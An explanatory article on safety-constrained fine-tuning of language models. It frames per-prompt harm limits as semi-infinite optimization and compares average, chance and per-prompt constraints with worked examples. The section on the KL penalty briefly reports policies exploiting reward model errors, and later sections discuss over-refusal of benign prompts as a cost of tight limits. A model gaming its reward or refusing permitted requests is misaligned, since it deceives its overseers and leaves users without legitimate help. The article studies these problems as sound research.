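# Fine-tuning language models under one safety constraint per input as semi-infinite optimization

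## The problem of one safety requirement for every prompt

Semi-infinite optimization deals with problems in which finitely many variables must satisfy infinitely many conditions. Engineers meet such problems when a limit has to hold at every moment of a robot's motion or at every point of a structure. Fine-tuning a language model can take the same form. The model has a fixed number of adjustable weights but can receive a practically endless variety of prompts, and a developer may want to make it as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harm of its answers below a limit for each prompt separately.

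### Policies, rewards and costs

A language model responds to a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to distributions a policy and write it π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's weights.

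Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust θ to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward r(x, y) scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The reward usually comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses that people have compared.

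A model can earn a high helpfulness reward for clearly answering a question it should refuse, so several groups train a separate cost c(x, y) for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) turns a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into a classifier that scores responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Cost scores can be badly wrong on single cases. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. An earlier cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, while the paper's classifier scored it 0.05. One such error hardly changes an average over thousands of prompts, but when each prompt has its own limit, the error determines which answers the model may give to that prompt.

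### The KL penalty

Reward models make mistakes as well, and a policy under strong pressure to score highly tends to end up exploiting them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists some symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters. The standard remedy is to keep the new policy close to the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this round of fine-tuning. Developers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

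KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The sum is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B one time in ten. A new policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence of 0.51, and one that reverses the proportions has a divergence of 1.76. In practice, training code estimates the sum from responses the policy has just generated, rather than computing it over all possible responses. It compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

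A coefficient β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use this penalty as of 2026, although *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that improved performance by dropping it (β = 0). The penalty matters for safety constraints even when the reward model is accurate. On a prompt where the reference model nearly always gives a harmful answer, the policy can meet the limit only by moving far from the reference model, which makes the penalty large.

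### The program

The whole problem now fits in two lines:

maximize over θ: E_x [ E_y[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

subject to: g(x, θ) = E_y[ c(x, y) ] − b ≤ 0 for every prompt x.

Here E_x is the average over prompts from some distribution D, E_y is the average over the policy's own responses to x, and b is the limit on expected cost. The violation g is positive where the expected cost exceeds the limit and negative where it falls below. Only the first line averages over prompts, so a gain in helpfulness on one prompt can make up for a loss on another, but a wide safety margin on one prompt can't make up for a violation on another.

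*On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods* (2019) explains that a "semi-infinite" problem has a finite-dimensional variable and infinitely many constraints.

Checking even one of these constraints takes work, because E_y is an average over responses and has to be estimated by sampling. If a policy answers a certain prompt harmfully once in a hundred times, a batch of a hundred responses will contain no harmful one about 37 percent of the time. Supervised versions of the problem can avoid this sampling. For its safety task, *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the probability of a given refusal text to be above one threshold on each unsafe prompt and below another on each safe prompt. This probability can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, without a cost classifier.

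### On how many prompts the limit holds

"Safe on all prompts" has at least four meanings in the literature. In the table, P_x is the probability over prompts from D, and α is a small share such as 5 percent.

| The limit holds | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| on average over prompts | E_x[ g(x, θ) ] ≤ 0 | large violations on some prompts, offset by margins on others |
| on a stated share of prompts | P_x[ g(x, θ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − α | violations of any size on a share α |
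| on almost every prompt | P_x[ g(x, θ) ≤ 0 ] = 1 | violations on prompts that have probability zero under D |
| on every prompt | g(x, θ) ≤ 0 for all x | no violation |

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use two prompts to show how a policy can meet a safety limit on average and still give an unsafe response. On their scale, a cost above zero is unsafe. The response to the first prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to the second has a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5 and the policy passes. This can also happen without negative costs. If the limit is 0.1, expected costs of 0 and 0.2 pass because their average is 0.1, although the second is over the limit.

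A safety measure can have a good average and still include bad cases. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most μ can still exceed a threshold τ in a share α of cases, whenever α·τ < μ. For example, if the mean may be 0.05 and anything above 0.5 is unacceptable, then any share under 10 percent can be unacceptable. Their method therefore uses a chance constraint, which limits this share. In their main experiments, they allow a share of 5 percent of safety examples.

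The first two rows of the table are not ordered by strictness. A policy with an expected cost of 1 on 5 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest satisfies a chance constraint with α = 0.05, yet its average cost is 0.05, which exceeds an average limit of 0.01. Hounie and colleagues object to chance constraints largely because they treat a prompt that slightly exceeds the limit the same as one that greatly exceeds it. A limit that holds on almost every prompt implies both of these weaker conditions.

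*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies this "almost every" form and describes it as the limiting case of a chance constraint, with no violations permitted. It also distinguishes this form from robust optimization, where the user specifies a set of cases and the solution has to work for all of them. The distinction matters in practice for language models because "almost every prompt" refers to a distribution that developers know only through samples, and the requirement doesn't cover an attack string that never occurs under that distribution. Requiring safety for "every prompt" does cover the string, but then someone has to define the set of prompts and find a way to search it.

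### Expected cost and single responses

All four conditions concern g, which already contains an average over responses. With a limit of 0.1, a policy meets the requirement on a prompt if every response has a harm score of 0.1, or if nine responses in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 1. If the prompt asks for nerve agent instructions, the second policy is much worse.

Some authors therefore put the limit on each response. Peng and colleagues call a model critically safe on a dataset if none of its responses to any prompt in it has a cost above zero. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for safe responses with a probability approaching one. They leave the model's weights unchanged and steer its choice of tokens as it generates a response, tracking how much of a safety budget remains. Their theorem applies to an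 ideal solution of that problem. In their tests, the practical version produced safe responses 91.04 percent of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3.

Ordinary fine-tuning cannot meet a safety limit that applies to every possible response. Language models usually give every token some probability above zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so if a harmful response to a prompt exists, plain sampling will produce it with some tiny probability whatever the weights are. A limit on expected cost can still be met when harmful responses have a small probability, and it also limits how often costly responses occur. When costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of at most b means that at most a share b/t of responses cost t or more (Markov's inequality). With b = 0.01, at most 2 percent of responses can cost 0.5 or more.

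### What is unusual about text

A typical semi-infinite program has one constraint for each point in a continuous region. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which brought semi-infinite programming into reinforcement learning, uses the example of a ship whose route has to keep pollution under a limit at every location in a region. The classical theory relies on the set of constraint indices (here, the locations) being compact, which for a region of ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its own edge. It also relies on the constraint function being continuous, so that a small change in location changes the pollution only a little. The survey by López (2005) assumes both throughout, and also that the gradient of the constraint with respect to the unknowns is continuous.

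Bigi and Tomassini (2026), in *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, show what the assumptions buy. For any candidate solution there is a worst location, where the violation reaches its maximum. The infinitely many constraints then reduce to one: the maximum violation must be at most zero. In the notation for prompts this reads

φ(θ) = max over x of g(x, θ) ≤ 0.

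Continuity also lets an inspector check a region by testing points in it. If the violation changes by at most L per unit of distance and the tested points on a line are 0.1 apart, then the violation at any point between them is at most 0.05·L higher than at the nearest tested point.

Prompts satisfy these assumptions only trivially. A model reads a limited amount of text, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and a finite set of constraints always has a worst one. Strictly speaking, the program is then not semi-infinite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 tokens give 50,000^1,000 strings, or about 10^4,699, which is too many for any computer to list. Without a bound on length, the set of strings is countably infinite, which is the setting that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts for responses. A worst prompt then need not exist, because the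 violations may approach a value that none of them reaches.

The loss of continuity is a more serious problem. Text is discrete, and two prompts that differ by one word can ask for completely different things. For example, a question about killing a frozen process on a computer changes meaning when a person's name replaces the word "process". No useful constant L exists, and testing one prompt guarantees nothing about similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn against solving a continuous problem on a fixed list of points because this ignores the constraint's continuity. A safety constraint over prompts has no such continuity, and most methods have to start from a finite list of prompts.

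### Multipliers

Most methods for constrained problems build on the Lagrangian, which turns a constraint into a price. One prompt and one adjustable number are enough to see how. Let t be the probability that the policy answers a borderline request in full instead of refusing. Suppose that a full answer costs 1, a refusal costs 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5, so that the constraint reads t − 0.5 ≤ 0. Suppose also that the reward minus the KL penalty comes to 2t − t². Without the constraint the best choice is t = 1, always to answer. The Lagrangian subtracts the violation, with a weight λ ≥ 0 that goes by the name of multiplier:

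L(t, λ) = 2t − t² − λ(t − 0.5).

For a fixed λ between 0 and 2, the best t is 1 − λ/2. A simple algorithm starts with λ = 0, finds the best t, adds the violation to λ, and repeats. In the first round t = 1, the violation is 0.5, and λ rises to 0.5. In the second, t = 0.75 and λ rises to 0.75. Each round halves the violation, so λ approaches 1 and t approaches 0.5, the best value that the constraint allows. If the limit had been loose enough to permit t = 1, λ would have stayed at zero. If the limit moves from 0.5 to 0.51, the attainable value of 2t − t² rises by about 0.01, which is the final λ times the change in the limit. A large multiplier therefore means that a small change in the limit has a large effect on the attainable value.

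In the example, the multiplier form and the constrained problem have the same best value because 2t − t² has a single peak. The corresponding function of a neural network's weights is not single-peaked, so the two values can differ.

### Candidate methods

The usual approach, which Safe RLHF popularized, puts a single multiplier on the average constraint. Per-prompt methods give each training prompt its own multiplier, which rises as long as that prompt's constraint is violated. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations to handle functions with many peaks. Instead of using an adjustable multiplier, exact penalty methods subtract a fixed multiple of the hinge max(0, g), which penalizes violations but gives no credit for satisfying a constraint by a margin. Cutting-plane methods solve the problem for a short list of prompts, search for a prompt whose constraint the solution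 violates, add it to the list and solve again. *An Inexact Primal-Dual Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Programming* (2018) classifies them as exchange methods that never drop a constraint. Sampling methods draw a finite set of prompts at random and enforce only their constraints.

Each of these methods raises three questions. The first is whether it converges or the weights and multipliers keep changing in response to each other. The second is whether a solution exists. If the classifier in the example gave even a refusal a cost of 0.1 while the limit was 0.05, no value of t would satisfy the constraint, and λ would grow without bound. The third is whether the method finds the hardest prompts. A prompt that neither the sample nor the search finds has no multiplier and adds nothing to any penalty, however badly the policy behaves on it.

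## What an average safety constraint guarantees and what it hides

The usual method, which applies a single multiplier to an average constraint, lowers the overall rate of harmful answers and provably converges under certain conditions. But even a policy that solves the averaged problem exactly can be several times over the limit on the most dangerous prompts.

### The standard method

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Their crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The workers then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate judgments (69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety) than when they gave one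 overall preference (61.7 percent).

The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and also from the safe or unsafe labels. If y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, the training loss is

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(y₂)),

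where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, so costs in this method carry a sign. Over three rounds of training, the cost models put between 84.5 and 95.6 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues start from a stricter problem than the one they solve. It requires a cost of at most zero for every response that the policy gives to every prompt. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replace it with a limit on the average:

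J_C(θ) = E_x[ E_y[ c(x, y) ] ] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how far below zero the average has to be. Training then alternates between two updates:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, then makes responses with a high value of r − λc more probable. The code adds the KL penalty and divides the result by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't also mean large steps.
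2. A moving average of recent costs serves as the estimate of J_C, and the multiplier changes by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C.

With the first round's settings (λ = 1 and α = 0.01), an average cost 5 points above the limit raises λ to 1.05, and an average 5 points below it lowers λ to 0.95. The same λ applies to every response in the batch, whether the prompt asks for a recipe or a weapon.

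After three rounds of this training, people judged 2.45 percent of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08 percent for the original Alpaca-7B model. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier, and none gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier rule for models that also take images. The 2.45 percent is itself an average over prompts, so the model could still answer a few prompts harmfully nearly every time.

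### The best policy for a given multiplier

The theory is simplest for a free policy, one that can give any probabilities to the responses to each prompt, whether or not a network could represent them. For a fixed λ, the best free policy reweights the reference model:

π_λ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)) / β ).

With this formula, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, reduce the constrained problem to a search for one number. Inserting π_λ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

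g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( (r − λc) / β ) ] ] + λb,

and the optimal multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. The slope of g is the limit b minus the average cost under π_λ. The second derivative is the variance of the cost over responses, averaged over prompts and divided by β, which is never negative. Raising λ therefore never raises the average cost, and a binary search can find the value at which the average meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues run this search on a small set of prompts with several reference responses each. They leave the model's weights unchanged and use r − λc to choose among sampled responses. The procedure corresponds to the constrained optimum when it ranks complete responses, but is only a heuristic when it steers the model token by token.

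A network can't represent every free policy. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) bound the resulting error. If some free policy meets the average constraint with a margin, the constrained problem and its multiplier form have the same optimal value, and π_λ at the optimal multiplier is the optimal policy. For a network, the analysis assumes that the weights can be set to match any free policy to within an error ν on every prompt. The duality gap is then at most proportional to ν. The reward and average safety score of the network trained at the optimal multiplier can each differ from their optimal values by an amount of order √ν. If ν is 0.0001, these differences are of order 0.01, multiplied by constants that grow with the multiplier.

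Their algorithm retrains the model for each new value of λ and estimates the average cost from 600 prompts with 64 responses each. In one run, they required the average safety score to rise by 9 points. It rose by 5.38 points after the first iteration and by between 11.30 and 11.72 after each of the next three, so even the average missed its target, ending more than 2 points too high. But across targets from 3 to 9 points, the method came closer to the target than a version that computes λ only once.

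### Final policies and averages over training

Retraining the model for every value of λ takes a lot of compute, so Dai and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier together in small steps. The two can then circle around the solution without reaching it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem that, in one dimension, is to maximize xy over x while minimizing it over y. The solution is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps of size α multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so with α = 0.1 the distance grows by 0.5 percent per step and doubles about every 140 steps. The numerical example in the previous section converged because each round used the exact best t.

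When the steps circle in this way, their average can be close to the solution even though no single step is. Many convergence theorems for these methods are about such averages. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) gives bounds for two algorithms. Over T rounds, the first algorithm's bounds contain terms that shrink as 1/√T, and the second's contain terms that shrink as 1/T^(1/4). Halving these terms therefore takes four times as many rounds for the first algorithm and sixteen times as many for the second, though the second needs fewer human comparisons per round. The remaining terms depend on the amount of human feedback and the length of the sampled conversations. The theorems cover policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, and the tests use an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions.

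Both bounds average the constraint over rounds as well, so a cautious policy in one round can offset an unsafe policy in another. They would apply if a developer saved the policy from every round and picked one at random for each conversation. Developers normally deploy the last policy, for which these theorems give no guarantee.

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for a modified algorithm that predicts the next gradient before each update. In their language-model code, the multiplier moves along 2g_t − g_(t−1), the current gradient plus its latest change, which damps the circling. For free policies, the distance to the optimal policy and multiplier has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. For network policies, sampling and approximation leave some error, so the final policy is near the optimum but may slightly violate the average limit. Zhang and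 colleagues also give a guarantee for an individual policy, the one trained at the optimal multiplier. For a version with noisy estimates and inexact retraining, they prove that the best round converges, but that round may not be the last.

Li and colleagues ran their language-model experiment with a learning rate about five times that in Safe RLHF, which was large enough to make the standard method unstable. At that rate, their version met the average constraint, while the standard version ended up less safe. The experiment supports the theory about circling but does not show how often the problem arises at ordinary learning rates.

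### A worked example with two groups of prompts

All these guarantees concern the average cost over prompts. To see what this average can hide, suppose that the costs are exact, the policy is unrestricted and the algorithm finds the true optimum. Complying with the request has a cost of 0.1 on 90 percent of prompts (the easy ones) and 1 on the other 10 percent (the hard ones). Complying always has a reward of 1, while refusing has a reward and cost of 0. The reference model complies half the time, β is 1, and the limit on the average cost is 0.1.

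The formula for π_λ gives odds of e^(1 − λc) to 1 for complying, so the policy complies with probability σ(1 − λc). Its average cost is

0.9 · 0.1 · σ(1 − 0.1λ) + 0.1 · 1 · σ(1 − λ).

With λ = 0, the policy complies with 73 percent of prompts in both groups, and the average cost is 0.139, which is over the limit of 0.1. The average cost falls to 0.114 with λ = 1 and to 0.089 with λ = 2. The search ends at about λ = 1.53, where the policy complies with σ(0.847) = 70 percent of easy prompts and σ(−0.53) = 37 percent of hard ones. The easy prompts then contribute 0.063 to the average cost and the hard prompts 0.037, so the total is 0.100 and the constraint holds exactly. But the expected cost on each hard prompt is 0.37, or 3.7 times the limit.

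The limit can instead apply to each prompt separately. On an easy prompt, the unconstrained policy's expected cost is 0.1 · 0.73 = 0.073, which is already within the limit, so the multiplier is 0. On a hard prompt, the policy may comply at most 10 percent of the time. Setting σ(1 − λ) = 0.1 gives 1 − λ = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so the multiplier λ is about 3.20.

| Constraint | Multiplier, easy / hard | Compliance, easy / hard | Average cost | Reward minus KL penalty |
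|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 0 | 73% / 73% | 0.139 | 0.620 |
| average at most 0.1 | 1.53 / 1.53 | 70% / 37% | 0.100 | 0.590 |
| average at most 0.07 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 66% / 10% | 0.070 | 0.522 |
| each prompt at most 0.1 | 0 / 3.20 | 73% / 10% | 0.076 | 0.531 |

An average constraint has a single multiplier, which penalizes a unit of cost equally on every prompt, so the policy reduces cost where doing so loses the least reward. With an average limit of 0.076, which allows the same total cost as the per-prompt policy, the objective is 0.539, compared with 0.531 for the per-prompt policy. If cost measures a harm that adds up across users, the average is the right quantity to limit. Per-prompt limits make sense when caution on a cooking question can't make up for a likely harmful answer to a question about poisons.

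The average constraint also gives less protection when dangerous prompts are rarer. Suppose only 1 percent of prompts are hard. The unconstrained policy has an average cost of 0.080, which is under the limit of 0.1, so the multiplier is zero and the policy complies with 73 percent of hard requests.

### Policies that are safe on average from the start

Peng and colleagues call the offsetting in the previous section's two-prompt example "safety compensation", and they base their case against expected-cost constraints on it. Once a policy passes the average test, an algorithm that checks only the average does not have to make it any safer and can use the rest of training to improve helpfulness. The multiplier λ shrinks while the average is below the limit, and the penalty on the remaining harmful responses shrinks with it.

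One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses to the dataset were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Training the same starting model with a method that penalizes only costs above zero did reduce the number of unsafe responses.

Part of this argument also applies to per-prompt constraints, since they average over responses. With signed costs, very safe responses can offset dangerous ones to the same prompt.

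### Tightening the average

One response is to keep the single multiplier and lower the limit. Dai and colleagues lowered theirs from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third. In the two-group example, an average limit of 0.07 works for the hard prompts, bringing compliance on them down to about 10 percent. But it also reduces compliance on easy prompts from 73 to 66 percent, although those prompts were never over their own limit.

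The right limit also depends on what share of prompts are hard. If the share is 1 percent instead of 10, the policy complies with 22 percent of hard requests under the same limit of 0.07, more than twice what the per-prompt limit allows. A developer who doesn't know which prompts are hard, or how common they are, can't calculate the right limit.

When costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge. As with responses, if the average is at most μ, then at most a share μ/t of prompts have an expected cost of t or more. With an average of 0.001, at most 1 percent of prompts can have an expected cost of 0.1 or more. For a service that receives a million prompts a day, that still allows up to 10,000 of them to be at or above that level. For a single prompt with probability p, the average limits the expected cost only to μ/p. For the average to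 guarantee an expected cost below 0.1 on a prompt that occurs once in a billion, it would have to be below 10^(−10).

Averages this low can make the policy refuse requests it could answer harmlessly. In the two-group example, an average of 0.001 requires a multiplier of about 55, and the policy then complies with only 1.1 percent of easy requests, because the classifier assigns a cost of 0.1 to answers on easy prompts. If it assigned harmless answers a cost of exactly zero, the developer could tighten the limit on the average without losing any of them. The effect of tightening therefore depends as much on the small costs assigned to ordinary answers as on the large costs assigned to dangerous ones.

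With signed costs, the bound is much weaker. If no prompt has an expected cost below −m, the share of prompts with an expected cost of t or above is at most (μ + m)/(t + m). In experiments with the cost model from Safe RLHF, Zhang and colleagues show very safe responses with costs near −20. If m = 20, an average of zero allows up to 80 percent of prompts to have an expected cost of 5 or more. This limit is reached when 80 percent of prompts have an expected cost of 5 and the other 20 percent have −20. Lowering the required average to −3 reduces the bound only to 68 percent.

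### Separate averages for groups of prompts

Another option is to divide the prompts into groups and limit the average in each. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) uses two groups to train a model that takes text and images. The training constraints allow harmful assistance on at most 10 percent of harmful prompts and refusals on at most 10 percent of benign prompts, and each limit has its own multiplier. Refusing everything no longer satisfies the constraints, because it exceeds the limit on benign refusals.

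The experiments showed that consistent scoring errors are a problem for any constraint on an average. Random errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent error shifts the average. If the scorer overstates the true rate by e and the multiplier settles at a positive value, the constraint holds the true rate at the limit minus e. Han used a small open model as the scorer, and it overstated refusals by 0.16. Meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0, even though the policy refused only about 2 percent of benign requests. The resulting pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm.

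A second failure came from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, which compares several responses to the same prompt. On a harmful prompt, the reward minus the penalty was 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the multiplier and p is the scorer's probability that the response gives harmful help. The standard algorithm subtracts the group's mean from this value and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels the factor 1 + λ, so raising λ does not change how the policy treats harmful prompts.

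Han corrected the scores with labeled examples and changed the scaling so that the multiplier kept its effect. Harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts fell from 8.9 percent under standard training to 4.8 percent, while refusals on 100 benign prompts rose from 1.3 to 4.0 percent. With the scaling change alone, harm was 7.6 percent. On a separate set of attacks unseen in training, harm fell from 28.9 to 12.8 percent, still above the 10 percent limit. A limit on average harm applies to the distribution of training prompts, so average harm on a different mix of prompts can exceed it.

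Finer groups bring the method closer to per-prompt constraints. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses one constraint per harm category because models can look safe on average while remaining less safe in a minority of categories. It adapts direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Each category has a safety margin that tightens while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once the model improves. In tests with two language models and against six other methods, Cat-DPO produced a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories, along with better overall helpfulness and harmlessness.

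The benefit depends on how well the categories separate easy prompts from hard ones. If the two groups in the worked example were separate categories, the category multipliers would be 0 and 3.20, the same as with per-prompt limits. If one category had nine easy prompts for every hard one, its multiplier would be 1.53 again, and the policy would comply with 37 percent of the hard requests in that category.

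## When a policy that meets every constraint exists

Dividing prompts into ever finer categories ends with one constraint and one multiplier for each prompt. If no policy meets every constraint, no choice of multipliers can produce one. Whether such a policy exists is easy to check prompt by prompt if the policy can set its responses to each prompt independently. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so meeting the constraint on one prompt can prevent it from meeting the constraint on another.

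### One small problem per prompt

A free policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other. The objective is an average of terms that each concern one prompt, and so does each constraint. The program therefore splits into a separate problem for every prompt x:

maximize over p: E_{y∼p}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

subject to: E_{y∼p}[ c(x, y) ] ≤ b,

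where p is a distribution over responses to x. Chittepu and colleagues solved this problem for an average over prompts, and their formula carries over with a multiplier that depends on the prompt:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ(x)·c(x, y)) / β ).

As λ(x) rises from zero, the expected cost on x falls from its unconstrained value toward the lowest cost of any response the reference model can produce. If the unconstrained value is within the limit b, λ(x) stays at zero. Otherwise, if the reference model can produce a response with cost below b, exactly one value of λ(x) brings the expected cost down to b.

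A free policy can therefore meet every constraint if each prompt has a response that has a cost of at most b and to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. The second condition comes from the KL penalty, which is infinite for a policy that uses a response the reference model never gives. A refusal usually satisfies both conditions, since it can answer any prompt and language models give every string some probability, but this requires the scorer to assign the refusal a cost of at most b. When a scorer's errors make a limit impossible to meet, as with the refusal limit in Han's experiments, the multiplier rises to the cap the developer has set, and the cap, rather than the limit, then determines the policy.

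A policy that meets every constraint may still have to move far from the reference model. In the two-group example, with its limit of 0.1, the policy refuses a hard prompt 90 percent of the time. If the reference model refuses half the time, this requires a multiplier of 3.20 and gives a KL divergence of 0.37. If the reference model refuses only once in a thousand times, the multiplier rises to 10.10 and the divergence to 5.89.

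### What a network cannot do

Language models turn their scores for tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. If a model chooses between answering and refusing, it answers with probability ε when the score for refusing is ln((1 − ε)/ε) higher than the score for answering. This gap is 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent and 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training toward a rule that forbids every harmful response therefore keeps pushing the weights up, while a small positive limit on expected cost requires only a finite gap.

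The same difficulty arises if costs cannot be negative and the limit is exactly zero. If costs can be negative, a policy can meet a limit of zero because the negative cost of refusals offsets a small probability of harm. Another reason Pandit and colleagues constrain expected cost is that constraining each response would require controlling the worst one in the whole response space, and they expect such optimization to be brittle.

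Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a training step that makes it refuse one prompt also changes its answers to others, so the constraints can no longer be handled separately. The set of feasible policies may also no longer be convex. If two unrestricted policies meet every constraint, so does choosing between them by coin flip for each response, because the expected cost is the average of theirs. But averaging the weights of two feasible networks doesn't guarantee a feasible network. Li and colleagues note that the problem stops being concave once the policy has to come from a parameterized family.

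A model that refuses every request satisfies all the limits on harm at once, provided that refusals score below the limit. Sharing weights therefore doesn't by itself make those limits incompatible. Such a model would be useless, but a developer can rule it out by adding constraints that require it to answer some requests.

### Prompts that look alike

The refusal thresholds that Hounie and colleagues set for unsafe and safe prompts are constraints of this kind. These thresholds conflict when a safe prompt closely resembles an unsafe one. Han's evaluation used such look-alikes from MOSSBench, a collection of benign requests that look risky. MOSSBench also has a contrast set that adds explicit malice to its scenarios.

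A small model shows when both requirements can hold. Suppose the network turns each prompt x into a vector of features h(x), and a final layer with weights w and offset a computes the score z(x) = w·h(x) + a. The model refuses with probability σ(z), so z is the log-odds of refusing. Refusing a harmful prompt x₁ at least 99 percent of the time requires z(x₁) ≥ ln 99 = 4.595. Refusing a benign prompt x₂ at most 1 percent of the time requires z(x₂) ≤ −4.595. Subtracting gives

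w·( h(x₁) − h(x₂) ) ≥ 9.19.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most W·δ, where W is the length of w and δ is the distance between the two feature vectors. So both constraints can hold only if W·δ is at least 9.19. With W = 10, the feature vectors must be at least 0.919 apart.

If δ is only 0.5, the largest possible gap is 5, and the developer can't meet both targets. The model could refuse the harmful prompt 92 percent of the time and the benign one 8 percent. If it refuses the benign prompt only 1 percent of the time, it can refuse the harmful one only 60 percent of the time. Looser targets of 90 and 10 percent would be feasible because they require a gap of 4.39.

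Fine-tuning can also move the features apart, so δ is not fixed. A large enough network can separate any two different prompts, although a steep change between near-identical inputs requires large weights and may not generalize to new pairs. But if a student and a poisoner type the same question, and the dataset labels one copy safe and the other unsafe, δ is zero whatever the model's size, and no policy can satisfy both constraints.

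### Strict feasibility

Multiplier methods usually require Slater's condition, which holds when some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. With a constraint on every prompt, there must be one policy and one margin m > 0 such that g(x) ≤ −m for all x. A policy does not qualify if its margins are all positive but shrink toward zero along a sequence of prompts.

The hard prompt from before shows why. With the reference model that refuses half the time, the multiplier that enforces a limit b is

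λ = 1 + ln( (1 − b)/b ).

The multiplier is 3.20 for b = 0.1, 5.60 for b = 0.01 and 10.21 for b = 0.0001. For b = 0, a free policy can still meet the constraint by always refusing, but it has no margin because no policy has a cost below zero. No finite multiplier enforces this limit, because the multiplier equals the rate at which loosening the limit improves the objective, and that rate is infinite at b = 0. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ only up to a fixed maximum, partly because the best value need not be finite.

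A margin rules this out. Let F be the objective (reward minus KL penalty), F* its best value under the constraints, and π̄ a policy with margin m. At the optimal multipliers, the Lagrangian of π̄ is at least F(π̄) + m·E_x[λ(x)]. Without a duality gap, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds F* at those multipliers, so

E_x[ λ(x) ] ≤ ( F* − F(π̄) ) / m.

For the hard prompt with b = 0.1, always refusing has a margin of 0.1 and an objective of −0.693, compared with −0.268 for the best policy. The upper bound on the multiplier is therefore 4.25, and its true value is 3.20. Halving the margin would double the bound if the objectives stayed the same.

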